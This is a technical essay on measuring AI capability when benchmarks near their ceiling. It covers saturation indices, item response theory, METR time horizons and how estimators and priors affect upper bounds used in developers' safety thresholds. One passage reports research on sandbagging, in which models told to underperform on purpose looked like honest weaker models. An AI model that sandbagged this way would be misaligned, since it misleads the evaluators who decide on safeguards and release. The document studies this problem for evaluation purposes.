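# Estimating AI capability when a benchmark is nearly solved

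## Benchmark ceilings and tests for dangerous capabilities

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or assignments that researchers give to AI models to measure and compare what the models can do. Each question or assignment is called an item, or a task if it is longer. An item might be a multiple-choice question about biology or a piece of broken software that the model has to repair. In most benchmarks, the evaluator marks each item as either passed or failed. The score is the share of items that the model passes.

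A developer who reports 92 percent on a set of mathematics problems wants readers to conclude that the model is good at mathematics, including problems outside the set. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this conclusion is always an inference and depends on some theory of what capability means, whether or not the evaluator has written that theory down.

Scores at either end of a benchmark's scale reveal little about how models differ in ability. A model that is bad at mathematics may score 0 percent, and so may one that is far worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, illustrates the same problem at the top of the scale, where a really good model and an extremely good one both score 100 percent. The highest score a benchmark can register is its ceiling, and models with abilities above the ceiling get the same score even if one is more capable.

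### Two senses of saturation

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it has stopped being useful for the strongest models, but they use the word for two different conditions.

One sign that a benchmark is nearly solved is that scores have come close to the maximum. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) sets the threshold at 80 percent accuracy. Of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models, 27 had passed that threshold in at least one of the three companies' model families. The rule is easy to apply but somewhat arbitrary, since a model at 80 percent still fails a fifth of the items, and those failures can distinguish it from other models.

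The other condition is that the top models differ by less than the noise. Any score on a finite set of items is partly luck, because a different draw of equally hard items would have given a slightly different result. If the leading models sit closer together than that luck would scatter them, their order means little. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into an index and applied it to 60 text benchmarks. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. If the ratio is R, the index is

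exp(−R²)

which equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls toward 0 as the gap outgrows the noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2 percent and the fifth 98.2, a difference of five problems. Akhtar and colleagues put the expected error at 3.4 percentage points, so R is about 0.3 and the index 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, 11.4 points separated first from fifth and the index was only 0.22. Across the whole collection 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, which the study counts as high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

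The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error of a score. The standard error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of items, n, but they replaced n with √n, which makes the noise look much larger. They did this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want size alone to decide the result. With all 500 items of MATH-500 counted, the same formula gives an expected error of about 0.7 points and an index of 0.14, which the study would class as low. The formula also treats the two models' luck as independent although both took the same items, which tends to overstate the noise further. When the researchers recomputed the index with the full n, the ranking of benchmarks from most to least crowded barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks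 stayed in the same one of five bands, so the ranking is much safer to rely on than the count.

The index also does not measure how close scores are to the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues' written definition of saturation requires the leading models to score both close together and near the ceiling, and they call it stagnation when the leaders cluster well below the ceiling. But their index uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so any tight cluster counts as saturated. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed benchmark, has an index of 0.99 even though its leading models score about 79 percent, which would not count as saturated under the 80 percent rule.

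They didn't simply use 100 percent because some items are broken, and a correct answer to a broken item may count as a failure. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models most often fail in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software-repair tasks, have tests that reject working solutions. The real ceiling on such a benchmark is below 100 percent, but nobody knows exactly how far below.

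The main obstacle to estimating how capable a single strong model is is a score near the benchmark's maximum, because a model that scores 99 percent leaves almost no failures to learn from. Models clustered at 79 percent are hard to rank, but each still fails about one item in five, and those failures show roughly where its limits are. The word "saturated" is most useful for benchmarks where the strongest models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer tell them apart.

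### Ability, difficulty and the logit

A percentage depends on which items happen to be in the test. To get at the quantity behind it, evaluators have borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it underlies large examinations such as the Graduate Record Examination. The theory places test-takers and items on one scale. A model has an ability, written θ, which nobody observes directly, and an item has a difficulty, written b. The simplest version, which *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) traces to work that Rasch published in 1960, gives the probability P that the model passes the item as

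P = σ(θ − b)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing it. The chance is 88 percent for a model 2 units above that level and 12 percent for one 2 units below.

Those units are logits. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), and is the inverse of σ. A pass rate of 88 percent, for example, means odds of about 7.4 to 1, and the logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. A percentage point is worth more logits near the ends of the scale. Going from 50 to 51 percent takes 0.04 logits, but if all the problems in MATH-500 were equally hard, the one-point gap between the fifth model and the first would be worth about 0.8 logits, some twenty times as much. We can't tell from the score alone whether such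 a small gap on a leaderboard reflects a considerable difference in ability or luck on five problems.

The two-parameter version adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. A model 2 logits above an item has an 88 percent chance of passing when a = 1, 98 percent when a = 2, and 73 percent when a = 0.5. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this item response model to the answers of 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. The item response model can also include a floor for lucky guesses, as in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), but in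 the data of Rivera and colleagues this improved the fit on only one benchmark.

The choice of formula affects the ability estimate. Under the one-parameter version, two models that pass the same number of items on the same test get the same estimate, whichever items they passed. Jo and Wilson point out that under the two-parameter version, the estimates can differ if the models miss items of different discrimination. The scale also has no natural zero or unit, so an ability of 3 can't be interpreted without knowing how these were set. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the evaluator must fix both by convention, for instance by setting the average ability in some group of models to 0.

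Item response theory also makes the ceiling problem precise. Rivera and colleagues write that an item every model passes is useless for comparing them. The best items are those whose difficulty is close to the ability being measured. Statisticians measure an item's usefulness at a given ability by its Fisher information, and for a model that passes nearly everything, nearly all the items are too easy to provide much information.

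### Time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports capability in hours, which are easier to explain to a policymaker than logits. It has a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it has paid skilled people to do the work and timed them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work by itself. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

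Time horizons use the time a task takes humans as an imperfect proxy for its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models with item response theory and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

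Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it cannot. By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that models could not do, even though it had just enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributed the wide interval to the benchmark being nearly saturated. In May METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it then had.

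In November, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This extended the scale's range, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

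### Ruling out a dangerous capability

Imprecise scores at the top of a leaderboard matter because developers of the most advanced models act on them. Several have published safety policies built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and by then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

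Under a policy of this kind, the developer wants to conclude from evidence that the model is below the capability threshold, so it needs an upper limit on what the model can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR staff member, says that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all adopted this framing and justify releasing a model in part by citing upper bounds on its risk.

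A low score can put an upper bound on a model's capability. Suppose the danger threshold is the ability to carry out a month-long research project unaided, and the test consists of research tasks that take a person one day. If the model fails most of them, the evaluator can argue that it is below the threshold, because a model able to do the month-long project would have managed the one-day tasks. If the model passes them all, the score gives no grounds for calling it safe, but does not show that it is dangerous either. The model may fail at tasks that take two days, or it may be able to do the whole month's work.

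Even a low score is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if its failures reflect its real ability. The evaluator may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Rivera and colleagues instructed models to sandbag and found that a model that did worse across the board looked just like an honest model of lower ability. They detected 84 percent of such runs, but they needed the model's earlier scores to do so.

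Capability thresholds tend to lie near or above the ceilings of the tests. A threshold describes an alarming capability, usually one that existing models lack when the developer sets it. Test items, however, have to be tasks that people can finish and that someone can mark at an affordable cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of extending METR's suite by 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt every task would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. As models improve, they therefore reach the top of the affordable tests at about the time when they might plausibly cross the threshold.

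When a model has passed, say, 97 items out of 100, the evaluator still has to tell the people deciding whether to release it how capable it is and how far wrong that estimate could be. An estimate that is too high may lead them to require costly safeguards early, and one that is too low may lead them to release a dangerous model without those safeguards.

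## Why a near-perfect score sets a lower limit but no upper one

A near-perfect score rules out low abilities but hardly any high ones. This follows from item response theory in a few lines of algebra, so people can agree on it even if they disagree about whether estimates near the ceiling are too high or too low.

### What an easy item contributes

For a single item marked pass or fail, Fisher information is the squared slope of the pass probability divided by the variance of the result:

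I(θ) = (dP/dθ)² / (P(1 − P))

The numerator reflects how much the chance of passing responds to a small change in ability, and the denominator how much luck there is in one result. Under the two-parameter formula the slope is aP(1 − P), so most of the fraction cancels and leaves a²P(1 − P). If the results on different items are independent once ability is fixed, their information adds up:

I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 − P)

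The standard error of the ability estimate is then 1/√I(θ), as Partchev (2004) explains in *A visual guide to item response theory*.

Each term is largest when P is one half and approaches 0 as P approaches 1, because it contains the factor 1 − P. The variation due to luck also shrinks, since a strong model nearly always passes an easy item, but the squared slope shrinks faster. Well above the item's difficulty, 1 − P is close to e^(−a(θ − b)), so with a = 1 each additional logit of ability divides the item's information by about 2.7. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a training run in which ability rose steadily from −7 to +7. The most informative questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, shifted from very easy at the start to very hard at the end.

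Items with high discrimination have this problem too. When a model's ability matches an item's difficulty, an item with a = 2 provides sixteen times as much information as one with a = 0.5. For a model 4 logits above both items, the a = 2 item provides only 0.0013, compared with 0.026 for the a = 0.5 item, because the pass rate on the a = 2 item has already flattened out near 100%.

Take a test of 40 items, all with difficulty 0 and slope 1:

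| Ability θ | Pass rate per item | Expected failures | Information | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | 10.0 | 0.32 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.49 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.74 | 14% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 1.19 | 48% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.94 | 76% |

In the bottom rows, the information almost equals the expected number of failures, because P(1 − P) is close to 1 − P, the chance of failing, when P is near 1. An evaluator can estimate a strong model's ability only from its failures, and a model at θ = 5 fails about one of these items in 150, so most runs through the test produce none. The standard errors in those rows also look more precise than they are, because they come from a large-sample approximation that works badly when the evaluator expects less than one failure. The 1.94 is better read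 as a sign that the test provides almost no information at that level than as a margin of error.

One harder item would help as much as about 14 easy ones. An item of difficulty 4 provides 0.25 units of information about a model at θ = 4, while each of the easy items provides about 0.018.

Real benchmarks have items of mixed difficulty, but often too few hard ones. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted an item response model to the results of 12 language models on 11 benchmarks. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had estimated abilities well above 3.0. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reanalysed 29,309 of those items and found that 88 percent provided almost no information (less than 0.0001) at the strongest model's ability level, compared with 44 percent at the median model's.

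The 88 percent figure was calculated as if every item's estimated difficulty were exact. When Mandujano Reyes averaged over the uncertainty in those difficulties, the share fell to 6.5 percent, because an item that might be harder than it looks has some chance of being informative. The cutoff is so low that even a small chance puts an item above it, so the drop doesn't mean most items are useful for measuring the strongest model.

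The number of items in a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its precision. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the vast majority of items in WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology with potential weapons uses, provided little information even about the median model. A small number of items with high discrimination provided most of it. *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, by Katupputhur Ramprasath, found that under 5 percent of items carried over 80 percent of the information on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and MedQA, a medical one. That result probably overstates the concentration, because some of the fitted discriminations exceeded 100. At such values, a model would go from almost certain failure on an item to almost certain success within a tenth of a logit of ability, and with at most 91 models in the data, they are more likely to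 come from overfitting.

Measurement can also be less precise for the strongest models on a benchmark that is far from solved. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson gave multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to a range of models and analysed the results of 29. The average pass rate was only 17 percent, yet information peaked at an ability level of θ = −0.35 and dropped above 0, where the strongest models were. But the researchers had removed 85 questions that no model answered correctly, since nobody can estimate a question's difficulty from failures alone. Some of those questions might have helped measure stronger models.

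### Which abilities a perfect score excludes

The likelihood of a result is the probability of getting it, viewed as a function of ability. For 40 passes on the 40 easy items it is P⁴⁰, which is the last column of the table. The likelihood curve stays near zero until about θ = 1, where the probability is only about four in a million. It climbs steeply between 2 and 5, reaches about 91 percent at θ = 6, and then keeps rising more slowly toward 1 without reaching it. *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* shows the same shape for a two-item test and notes that the curve has no maximum, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

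On this curve, a model at θ = 10 would almost always get a perfect score, while one at θ = 2 would get it 0.6 percent of the time, so a perfect score favours θ = 10 over θ = 2 by about 160 to 1. A model at θ = 4 would get a perfect score 48 percent of the time, so the score favours θ = 10 over θ = 4 by only about 2 to 1. Replacing θ = 10 with a higher value barely changes that ratio, because the chance of a perfect score can't go above 1.

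The evaluator can turn the low end of the curve into an exact limit. Let p be the model's chance of passing each item. The one-sided 95 percent limit is the value of p at which a perfect score would have had a 5 percent chance:

p⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.928

If the passes are genuine and independent, the evaluator can report with 95 percent confidence that the model passes at least 92.8 percent of such items. On the ability scale, this means with the same confidence that θ is at least ln(0.928/0.072), or about 2.55.

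A shortcut gives nearly the same answer for any number of items, n. The exact limit is the failure rate q that solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 40 items, it gives an upper limit of 7.5 percent, close to the exact 7.2.

Under the same rule, the lower limit on ability is roughly ln(n/3), so it rises slowly as easy items are added. Doubling the number of items adds only about 0.7 logits, and establishing that θ is at least 5 would take about 450 passes in a row.

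No such calculation produces an upper limit. An evaluator can exclude an ability as too high only if the result is surprisingly bad for a model of that ability, and a perfect score is the best possible result. Harder items raise the lower limit but still set no upper one if the model passes them all. Forty passes on items of difficulty 4, for example, would raise the lower limit to 6.55. Conversely, a score of 0 out of 40 on the original items would show that θ is at most −2.55 but set no lower limit.

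A single failure restores an upper limit, but not a very useful one. With 39 passes out of 40, the one-sided 95 percent lower and upper limits on the log-odds of passing are about 2.06 and 6.66. A model at the upper limit would fail about one such item in 780, while a model at the lower limit would fail about one in nine. The upper limit also depends entirely on that one failure, so it disappears if the item turns out to be faulty.

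### Changing the scale

An infinite estimate may look like a defect of an unbounded scale, and one proposed remedy is to bound the scale. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, studied a scale on which 0 means performing none of the tasks in a domain and 1 means performing all of them. Choi reasoned that if a bounded scale helps anywhere, it should help among strong test-takers on a test that is too easy for them.

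Choi simulated examinees with a standard two-parameter model, kept the items fixed, and raised the examinees' average ability until 24.7 percent of them had perfect scores. Among the top fifth of examinees, the number of distinct ability estimates fell from 369 to about 43 on the usual scale and from 368 to about 43 on the bounded one. The rank correlation between estimated and true ability in that group fell from about 0.54 to 0.28 on both scales. The perfect scorers all had the same record of passes, so any scoring method based on that record, including the bounded scale, must give them the same estimate, and telling them apart requires other evidence.

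Examinees with perfect scores can still differ considerably in ability. In a separate simulation with 20 items, Choi found that their true abilities ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 on the bounded scale.

A bounded scale can make the problem harder to see. On Choi's scale, the standard error from the information formula falls toward zero at the top, whereas on the usual scale it grows without limit. Choi calls this fall an artefact of fixing the pass probability at exactly 1 at the top of the scale. Percentages can similarly make an ability estimate look more precise than it is. After 40 passes, the evaluator knows the model's pass rate on such items to within about 7 percentage points, but those 7 points cover every ability from 2.55 upward.

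### Repeated runs and related tasks

Evaluators often run a model several times on each task because its answers vary between runs. Ten runs of each of the 40 easy tasks would give 400 results. If the model passed every time and all 400 results were independent, the lower limit on θ would rise from 2.55 to 4.89.

Repeated attempts at the same task are unlikely to be independent. A model that has solved a task once will probably solve it again, even if it couldn't solve another task that people find equally hard. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) addresses a similar problem for benchmarks that a language model grades. It splits the variation in scores into parts due to the items, the grading model, the individual run and other sources. Only adding graders, not items, can average out a grader's tendency to favour a particular system. Similarly, repeated runs average out the luck of single attempts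 but don't show how the model would do on other tasks.

A standard correction for related results gives a rough idea of the cost. If there are m results in each group and any two results in a group have correlation ρ, then N results are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 400 results are worth about 73, and the lower limit is about 3.17 instead of 4.89. Even with unlimited runs, the 40 tasks would never be worth more than 80 independent results.

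Even independent repeats would be an inefficient way to measure a strong model. At θ = 4, the 400 runs of the easy tasks would provide as much information as one run each of 28 different tasks of difficulty 4.

Tasks from one family, such as five bugs in the same piece of software, need the same correction, because skill with that software may let a model fix all five. Suppose the 40 tasks come from eight families of five. If results within each family have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 tasks provide about as much information as 13 independent ones, and a perfect score sets a lower limit of roughly 1.4 on θ. If the tasks in a family always pass or fail together, there are only eight independent results and the lower limit drops to 0.79.

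The evaluator also can't use a perfect score to estimate how correlated the task results are, because that requires some results to differ. The evaluator has to estimate the correlation from models that failed some of the tasks and assume that the strong model's failures would cluster in the same way.

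## What different estimators report from the same near-perfect score

An estimator is a rule that turns test results into a single number, here an estimate of a model's ability. On the 40-item test described above, where every item has difficulty 0 and slope 1, the standard estimators give about 1.0 to 1.1 logits for a model that passes 30 items. If the model passes all 40, the estimates range from 2.65 to infinity.

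### Maximum likelihood and Warm's correction

Most of these estimators solve some version of one equation, whose variants Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, sets side by side. For items of slope 1 it is

(items passed) − ΣP(θ) + r(θ) = 0

Here ΣP(θ) is the number of items that a model of ability θ would pass on average, and r(θ) is a correction that depends on the estimator.

Maximum likelihood has no correction, so its estimate is the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. With 39 passes, P is 39/40 and the estimate is ln 39, or 3.66. With 40 passes, P would have to be exactly 1, so the estimate is infinite.

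Analysts often cap such estimates, as Sinharay does at 4 in a set of simulations. The choice of cap affects the bias of maximum likelihood. On the 40-item test, the average estimate for a model at θ = 3 is 3.12 with a cap of 4, 3.41 with a cap of 6, and infinite with no cap.

Warm (1989), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, derived a correction that removes the leading part of maximum likelihood's bias, the part that shrinks in proportion to the number of items. The correction is

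r = J/(2I), where J = Σ P′P″/(P(1 − P))

I is the Fisher information, and P′ and P″ are the first and second derivatives of the pass probability. When all the items are identical with slope 1, J/I is simply 1 − 2P, and for a perfect score the equation becomes

40 − 40P + (1 − 2P)/2 = 0

This gives P = 40.5/41, so θ = ln 81 ≈ 4.39. The correction has the same effect as adding half a pass and half a failure to the model's record.

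David Firth's 1993 correction for logistic regression gives the same answer here. It multiplies the likelihood by the Jeffreys prior, which is the square root of the Fisher information, and picks the estimate that maximizes the product. According to software documentation from the University of Warwick, these estimates are always finite, and their bias shrinks with the square of the sample size.

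Warm's estimate for a perfect score on n such items is always ln(2n + 1). This is finite but not necessarily informative, because it depends only on the length of the test. With 400 easy items instead of 40, the estimate would be 6.69, even for a model far above that level.

Warm proved that the correction reduces bias for long tests, and in two simulation studies it did better than maximum likelihood and a Bayesian alternative over a wide range of abilities. On the 40-item test, it works very well for a model at θ = 3, with an average estimate of 2.97. But it underestimates stronger models, averaging 3.71 at θ = 4 and 4.11 at θ = 5, because no score can produce an estimate above 4.39.

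Warm also assumed that the evaluator knows the items' difficulties exactly. In practice these are estimates too. Zhang and Lu (2007) warn in *Refinement of a Bias-Correction Procedure for the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* that treating them as known can lead to misleading inferences about ability. If the 40 items really had a difficulty of −1, Warm's estimate should be 3.39 rather than 4.39. Errors of that size are most likely for very easy items, since few models fail them.

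### Adding a prior

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each ability is before the test. The prior is usually a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. The evaluator multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to sum to 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution after the test.

The posterior mode is the peak of the posterior. In the equation above, it corresponds to the correction

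r = −(θ − m)/s²

which pulls the estimate toward m, and pulls harder when s is small. This pull is called shrinkage. With m = 0 and s = 1, a perfect score gives the equation 40(1 − P) = θ, whose solution is 2.65. With s = 2 the right-hand side becomes θ/4 and the solution is 3.73.

The posterior mean averages over the whole posterior:

∫ θ L(θ) p(θ) dθ / ∫ L(θ) p(θ) dθ

where L is the likelihood and p the prior. Sinharay credits this estimator to Bock and Mislevy, who published it in 1982 for adaptive tests, in which a computer re-estimates ability after each answer. For a perfect score the mean is higher than the mode here, because the posterior has a longer tail on the upper side.

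| Estimator | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 3.66 |
| Warm | 4.39 | 3.27 |
| Posterior mean, prior SD 2 | 4.05 | 3.28 |
| Posterior mode, prior SD 2 | 3.73 | 3.07 |
| Posterior mean, prior SD 1 | 2.73 | 2.46 |
| Posterior mode, prior SD 1 | 2.65 | 2.38 |

A model at 2.65 would fail about one such item in 15, and a model at 4.39 would fail about one in 82.

Under the prior with standard deviation 1, a perfect score still leaves a 39 percent probability that the model's ability is below 2.55, the 95 percent lower confidence limit calculated earlier. The probability is this high because abilities above 2.55 are rare under that prior, so many perfect scores would come from less able models that got lucky. The confidence limit doesn't depend on any assumption about which abilities are common.

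Chang, Porcino and colleagues (2020) argue for strong priors in *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model*. Using a questionnaire about capacity for work, calibrated on roughly 5,000 US disability benefit claimants, they tested how well each scoring method predicted the answers of held-out claimants. Warm's method did consistently badly, and they concluded that the correction "does more harm than good". The posterior mean did better with a normal prior cut off at both ends. They justify the cutoff by arguing that scoring someone means placing them among the people used for calibration. In a normal distribution, only about one person in 1.7 million scores more than five standard deviations from the mean, so even a calibration sample of 1.7 million people would give little reason to report such a score.

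That argument is convincing for another benefits claimant but much weaker for a new AI model built to outperform every model in the calibration data. If the cutoff is at 5, the posterior probability of an ability above 5 is zero, whatever the model's test score.

### The probability of crossing a threshold

Suppose a developer's capability threshold corresponds to θ = 4. After 40 passes in 40, the posterior probability that the model is above this threshold is 1.7 percent if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and 48 percent if it has a standard deviation of 2. A developer that released models only when this probability was under 5 percent would release the model with the first prior and hold it back with the second, even though the test results are the same.

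Before the test, the probability of an ability above 4 is about 1 in 32,000 under the narrower prior and about 1 in 44 under the wider one. The perfect score multiplies the first probability by about 530 and the second by about 21. Both change considerably, but not enough to offset the initial 700-fold difference between them.

The likelihood of a perfect score is nearly flat above θ = 6, so the posterior there has almost the same shape as the upper tail of the prior. For example, θ = 8 is about as probable relative to θ = 7 after the test as it was before.

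Two priors can give the same probability of crossing the threshold and still lead to different posteriors. A normal prior with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 gives an ability above 4 a probability of 1 in 44, the same as the prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. After the perfect score, that probability rises to 20 percent under the first prior and 48 percent under the second. Under the first, many of the models below the threshold have abilities of about 3, where perfect scores are fairly common, so the test can't exclude them. Under the second, far more of the models below the threshold are weak enough for the test to rule out.

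The Jeffreys prior, used above only as a bias correction, can also serve as a full prior. After a perfect score, it gives a probability of about 77 percent that θ > 4. Statisticians often use it as a default when they want a prior that is only weakly informative, but it is strongly informative near the ceiling.

A single failure also changes these probabilities a lot. With 39 passes, they fall to 0.3 percent for the standard deviation of 1 and 17 percent for the standard deviation of 2.

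### Correct on average and too low for strong models

A posterior is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of, say, 20 percent happen 20 percent of the time. Bayes' rule guarantees this when abilities follow the prior and the item response model is right. If a large population of models has abilities drawn from a standard normal distribution, the models that score 40 out of 40 will have an average ability of 2.73, which is the posterior mean. About 70 percent of them will have an ability below 3. These are good models that had some luck, and they outnumber the excellent ones because excellent models are rare in this population.

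The posterior mean can't go above 2.73, so it underestimates a model at θ = 4 by at least 1.27 logits every time the model takes the test. The 95 percent interval also always misses this model's true ability, because it runs from about 1.7 to 3.9 after a perfect score and moves down with any failures. Coverage, the share of occasions on which an interval contains the true value, is therefore zero at θ = 4. It still averages 95 percent over the population because models that strong are too rare to affect the average.

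Both statements are correct, but they answer different questions. An evaluator can estimate how capable perfect scorers tend to be by averaging over models with the same result. Checking whether the procedure would recognise a dangerous model requires averaging over the possible results of one strong model, and in that case shrinkage makes the estimates too low.

Shrinkage fades as data accumulate. Sinharay simulated test-takers at abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on tests of 12, 60, 240 and 1,200 items, with 100,000 repetitions each. The longer tests repeated the same 12 items, whose difficulties came from a normal distribution around 0. The average estimates were often visibly off on short tests but converged on the true abilities as the tests grew. Maximum likelihood and Warm's method converged much faster than the posterior mode and mean, but even with a prior centred on 0, the posterior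 mode and mean ended up essentially correct for the test-takers at −2 and 2.

An ability of 2 isn't very near the ceiling of such a test, and Sinharay's result gives little reassurance about higher abilities because information falls steeply above 2. A normal prior with standard deviation 1 carries as much weight as one unit of Fisher information. Matching that weight takes 4 items of difficulty 0 for a model at θ = 0, about 10 at θ = 2, and about 150 at θ = 5.

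In Choi's simulations on the bounded scale, priors reduced the typical error overall but made estimates too low for the most able test-takers. Choi generated 2,000 test-takers and 20 items that allowed for lucky guesses, and repeated the simulation 20 times. The typical error was 0.084 for the posterior mean, 0.085 for the posterior mode and 0.093 for maximum likelihood. Among the top fifth by true ability, the posterior mean was too low by 0.036 on average and the mode by 0.019, while maximum likelihood was about right.

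When Choi looked at the perfect scorers instead, every method overestimated their ability. Their true abilities averaged 0.886, but the posterior mean gave them 0.932, the mode 0.957 and maximum likelihood 1.000. Maximum likelihood is expected to be too high here because some perfect scorers were lucky. The posterior mean should correct for luck, and with the right prior and exact item parameters it would have averaged close to 0.886. Errors in the estimated item parameters are one possible reason it didn't.

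The methods disagree much more when the test is short. Choi also reanalysed a five-question section of the Law School Admission Test, which 298 of 1,000 people had answered perfectly. For those 298, the posterior mean was 0.67, the posterior mode 0.75 and the maximum-likelihood estimate 1.00. The mean is below the mode here, the reverse of the 40-item example, because the scale ends at 1 and the posterior's long tail is on the lower side.

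### When the prior comes from older models

The posterior is guaranteed to be calibrated only if the new model is a typical draw from the population the prior describes. But evaluators usually have data on older models, and the model they most need to assess is probably better than nearly all of them. In the 40-item example, suppose older models had a mean ability of 0 and the current generation has a mean of 2, both with standard deviation 1. An evaluator using the older models' prior would report a posterior mean of 2.73 and a 1.7 percent probability that θ exceeds 4. With the current generation's prior, these would be 3.46 and 20 percent.

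Choi tested a similar mismatch in one simulation with 25 items and 1,500 test-takers, where each method had to predict a person's expected share of passes across the whole set. When the test-takers came from the population used for calibration, standard item response theory had a typical error of 0.075, compared with 0.083 for the raw score. When the test-takers' average ability was 3 logits higher, the error for item response theory rose to 0.094, while the raw score's fell to 0.054. The prior still pulled every estimate toward an average that no longer applied, and Choi describes shrinkage in this situation as "a pure cost".

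Using the posterior for one model as the prior for its successor can make the estimate less accurate, because it treats ability as fixed when it is rising. Choi tested the equivalent on 1,200 simulated learners who improved over six rounds of five questions each. By the last round, carrying the posterior forward gave a typical error of 0.230, compared with 0.122 when every round started from the original prior. The carried-forward posterior had a standard deviation of only 0.057, so the typical error was about four times as large as the posterior implied. Widening the posterior before each reuse cut the error to 0.106, but the estimated improvement was still only 0.41, compared with a true improvement of 0.55.

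Recalibrating the test on newer models solves part of the problem but can shift the ability scale. Choi kept the abilities of 200 reference test-takers fixed, raised the average of the population around them from 0 to 3, and re-estimated the item difficulties each time. On the usual scale, the estimates for those 200 people moved by 71 percent of the spread in scores. A capability threshold set at θ = 4 would therefore represent a different level of real capability after recalibration, unless the evaluator fixed the difficulties of some items as an anchor.

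Hierarchical models estimate the prior from data, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose it. In the simplest version, each model's ability is a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the analysis estimates μ and τ along with the abilities. If s is the standard error from a model's own test results, its final estimate is approximately

μ + w(θ̂ − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

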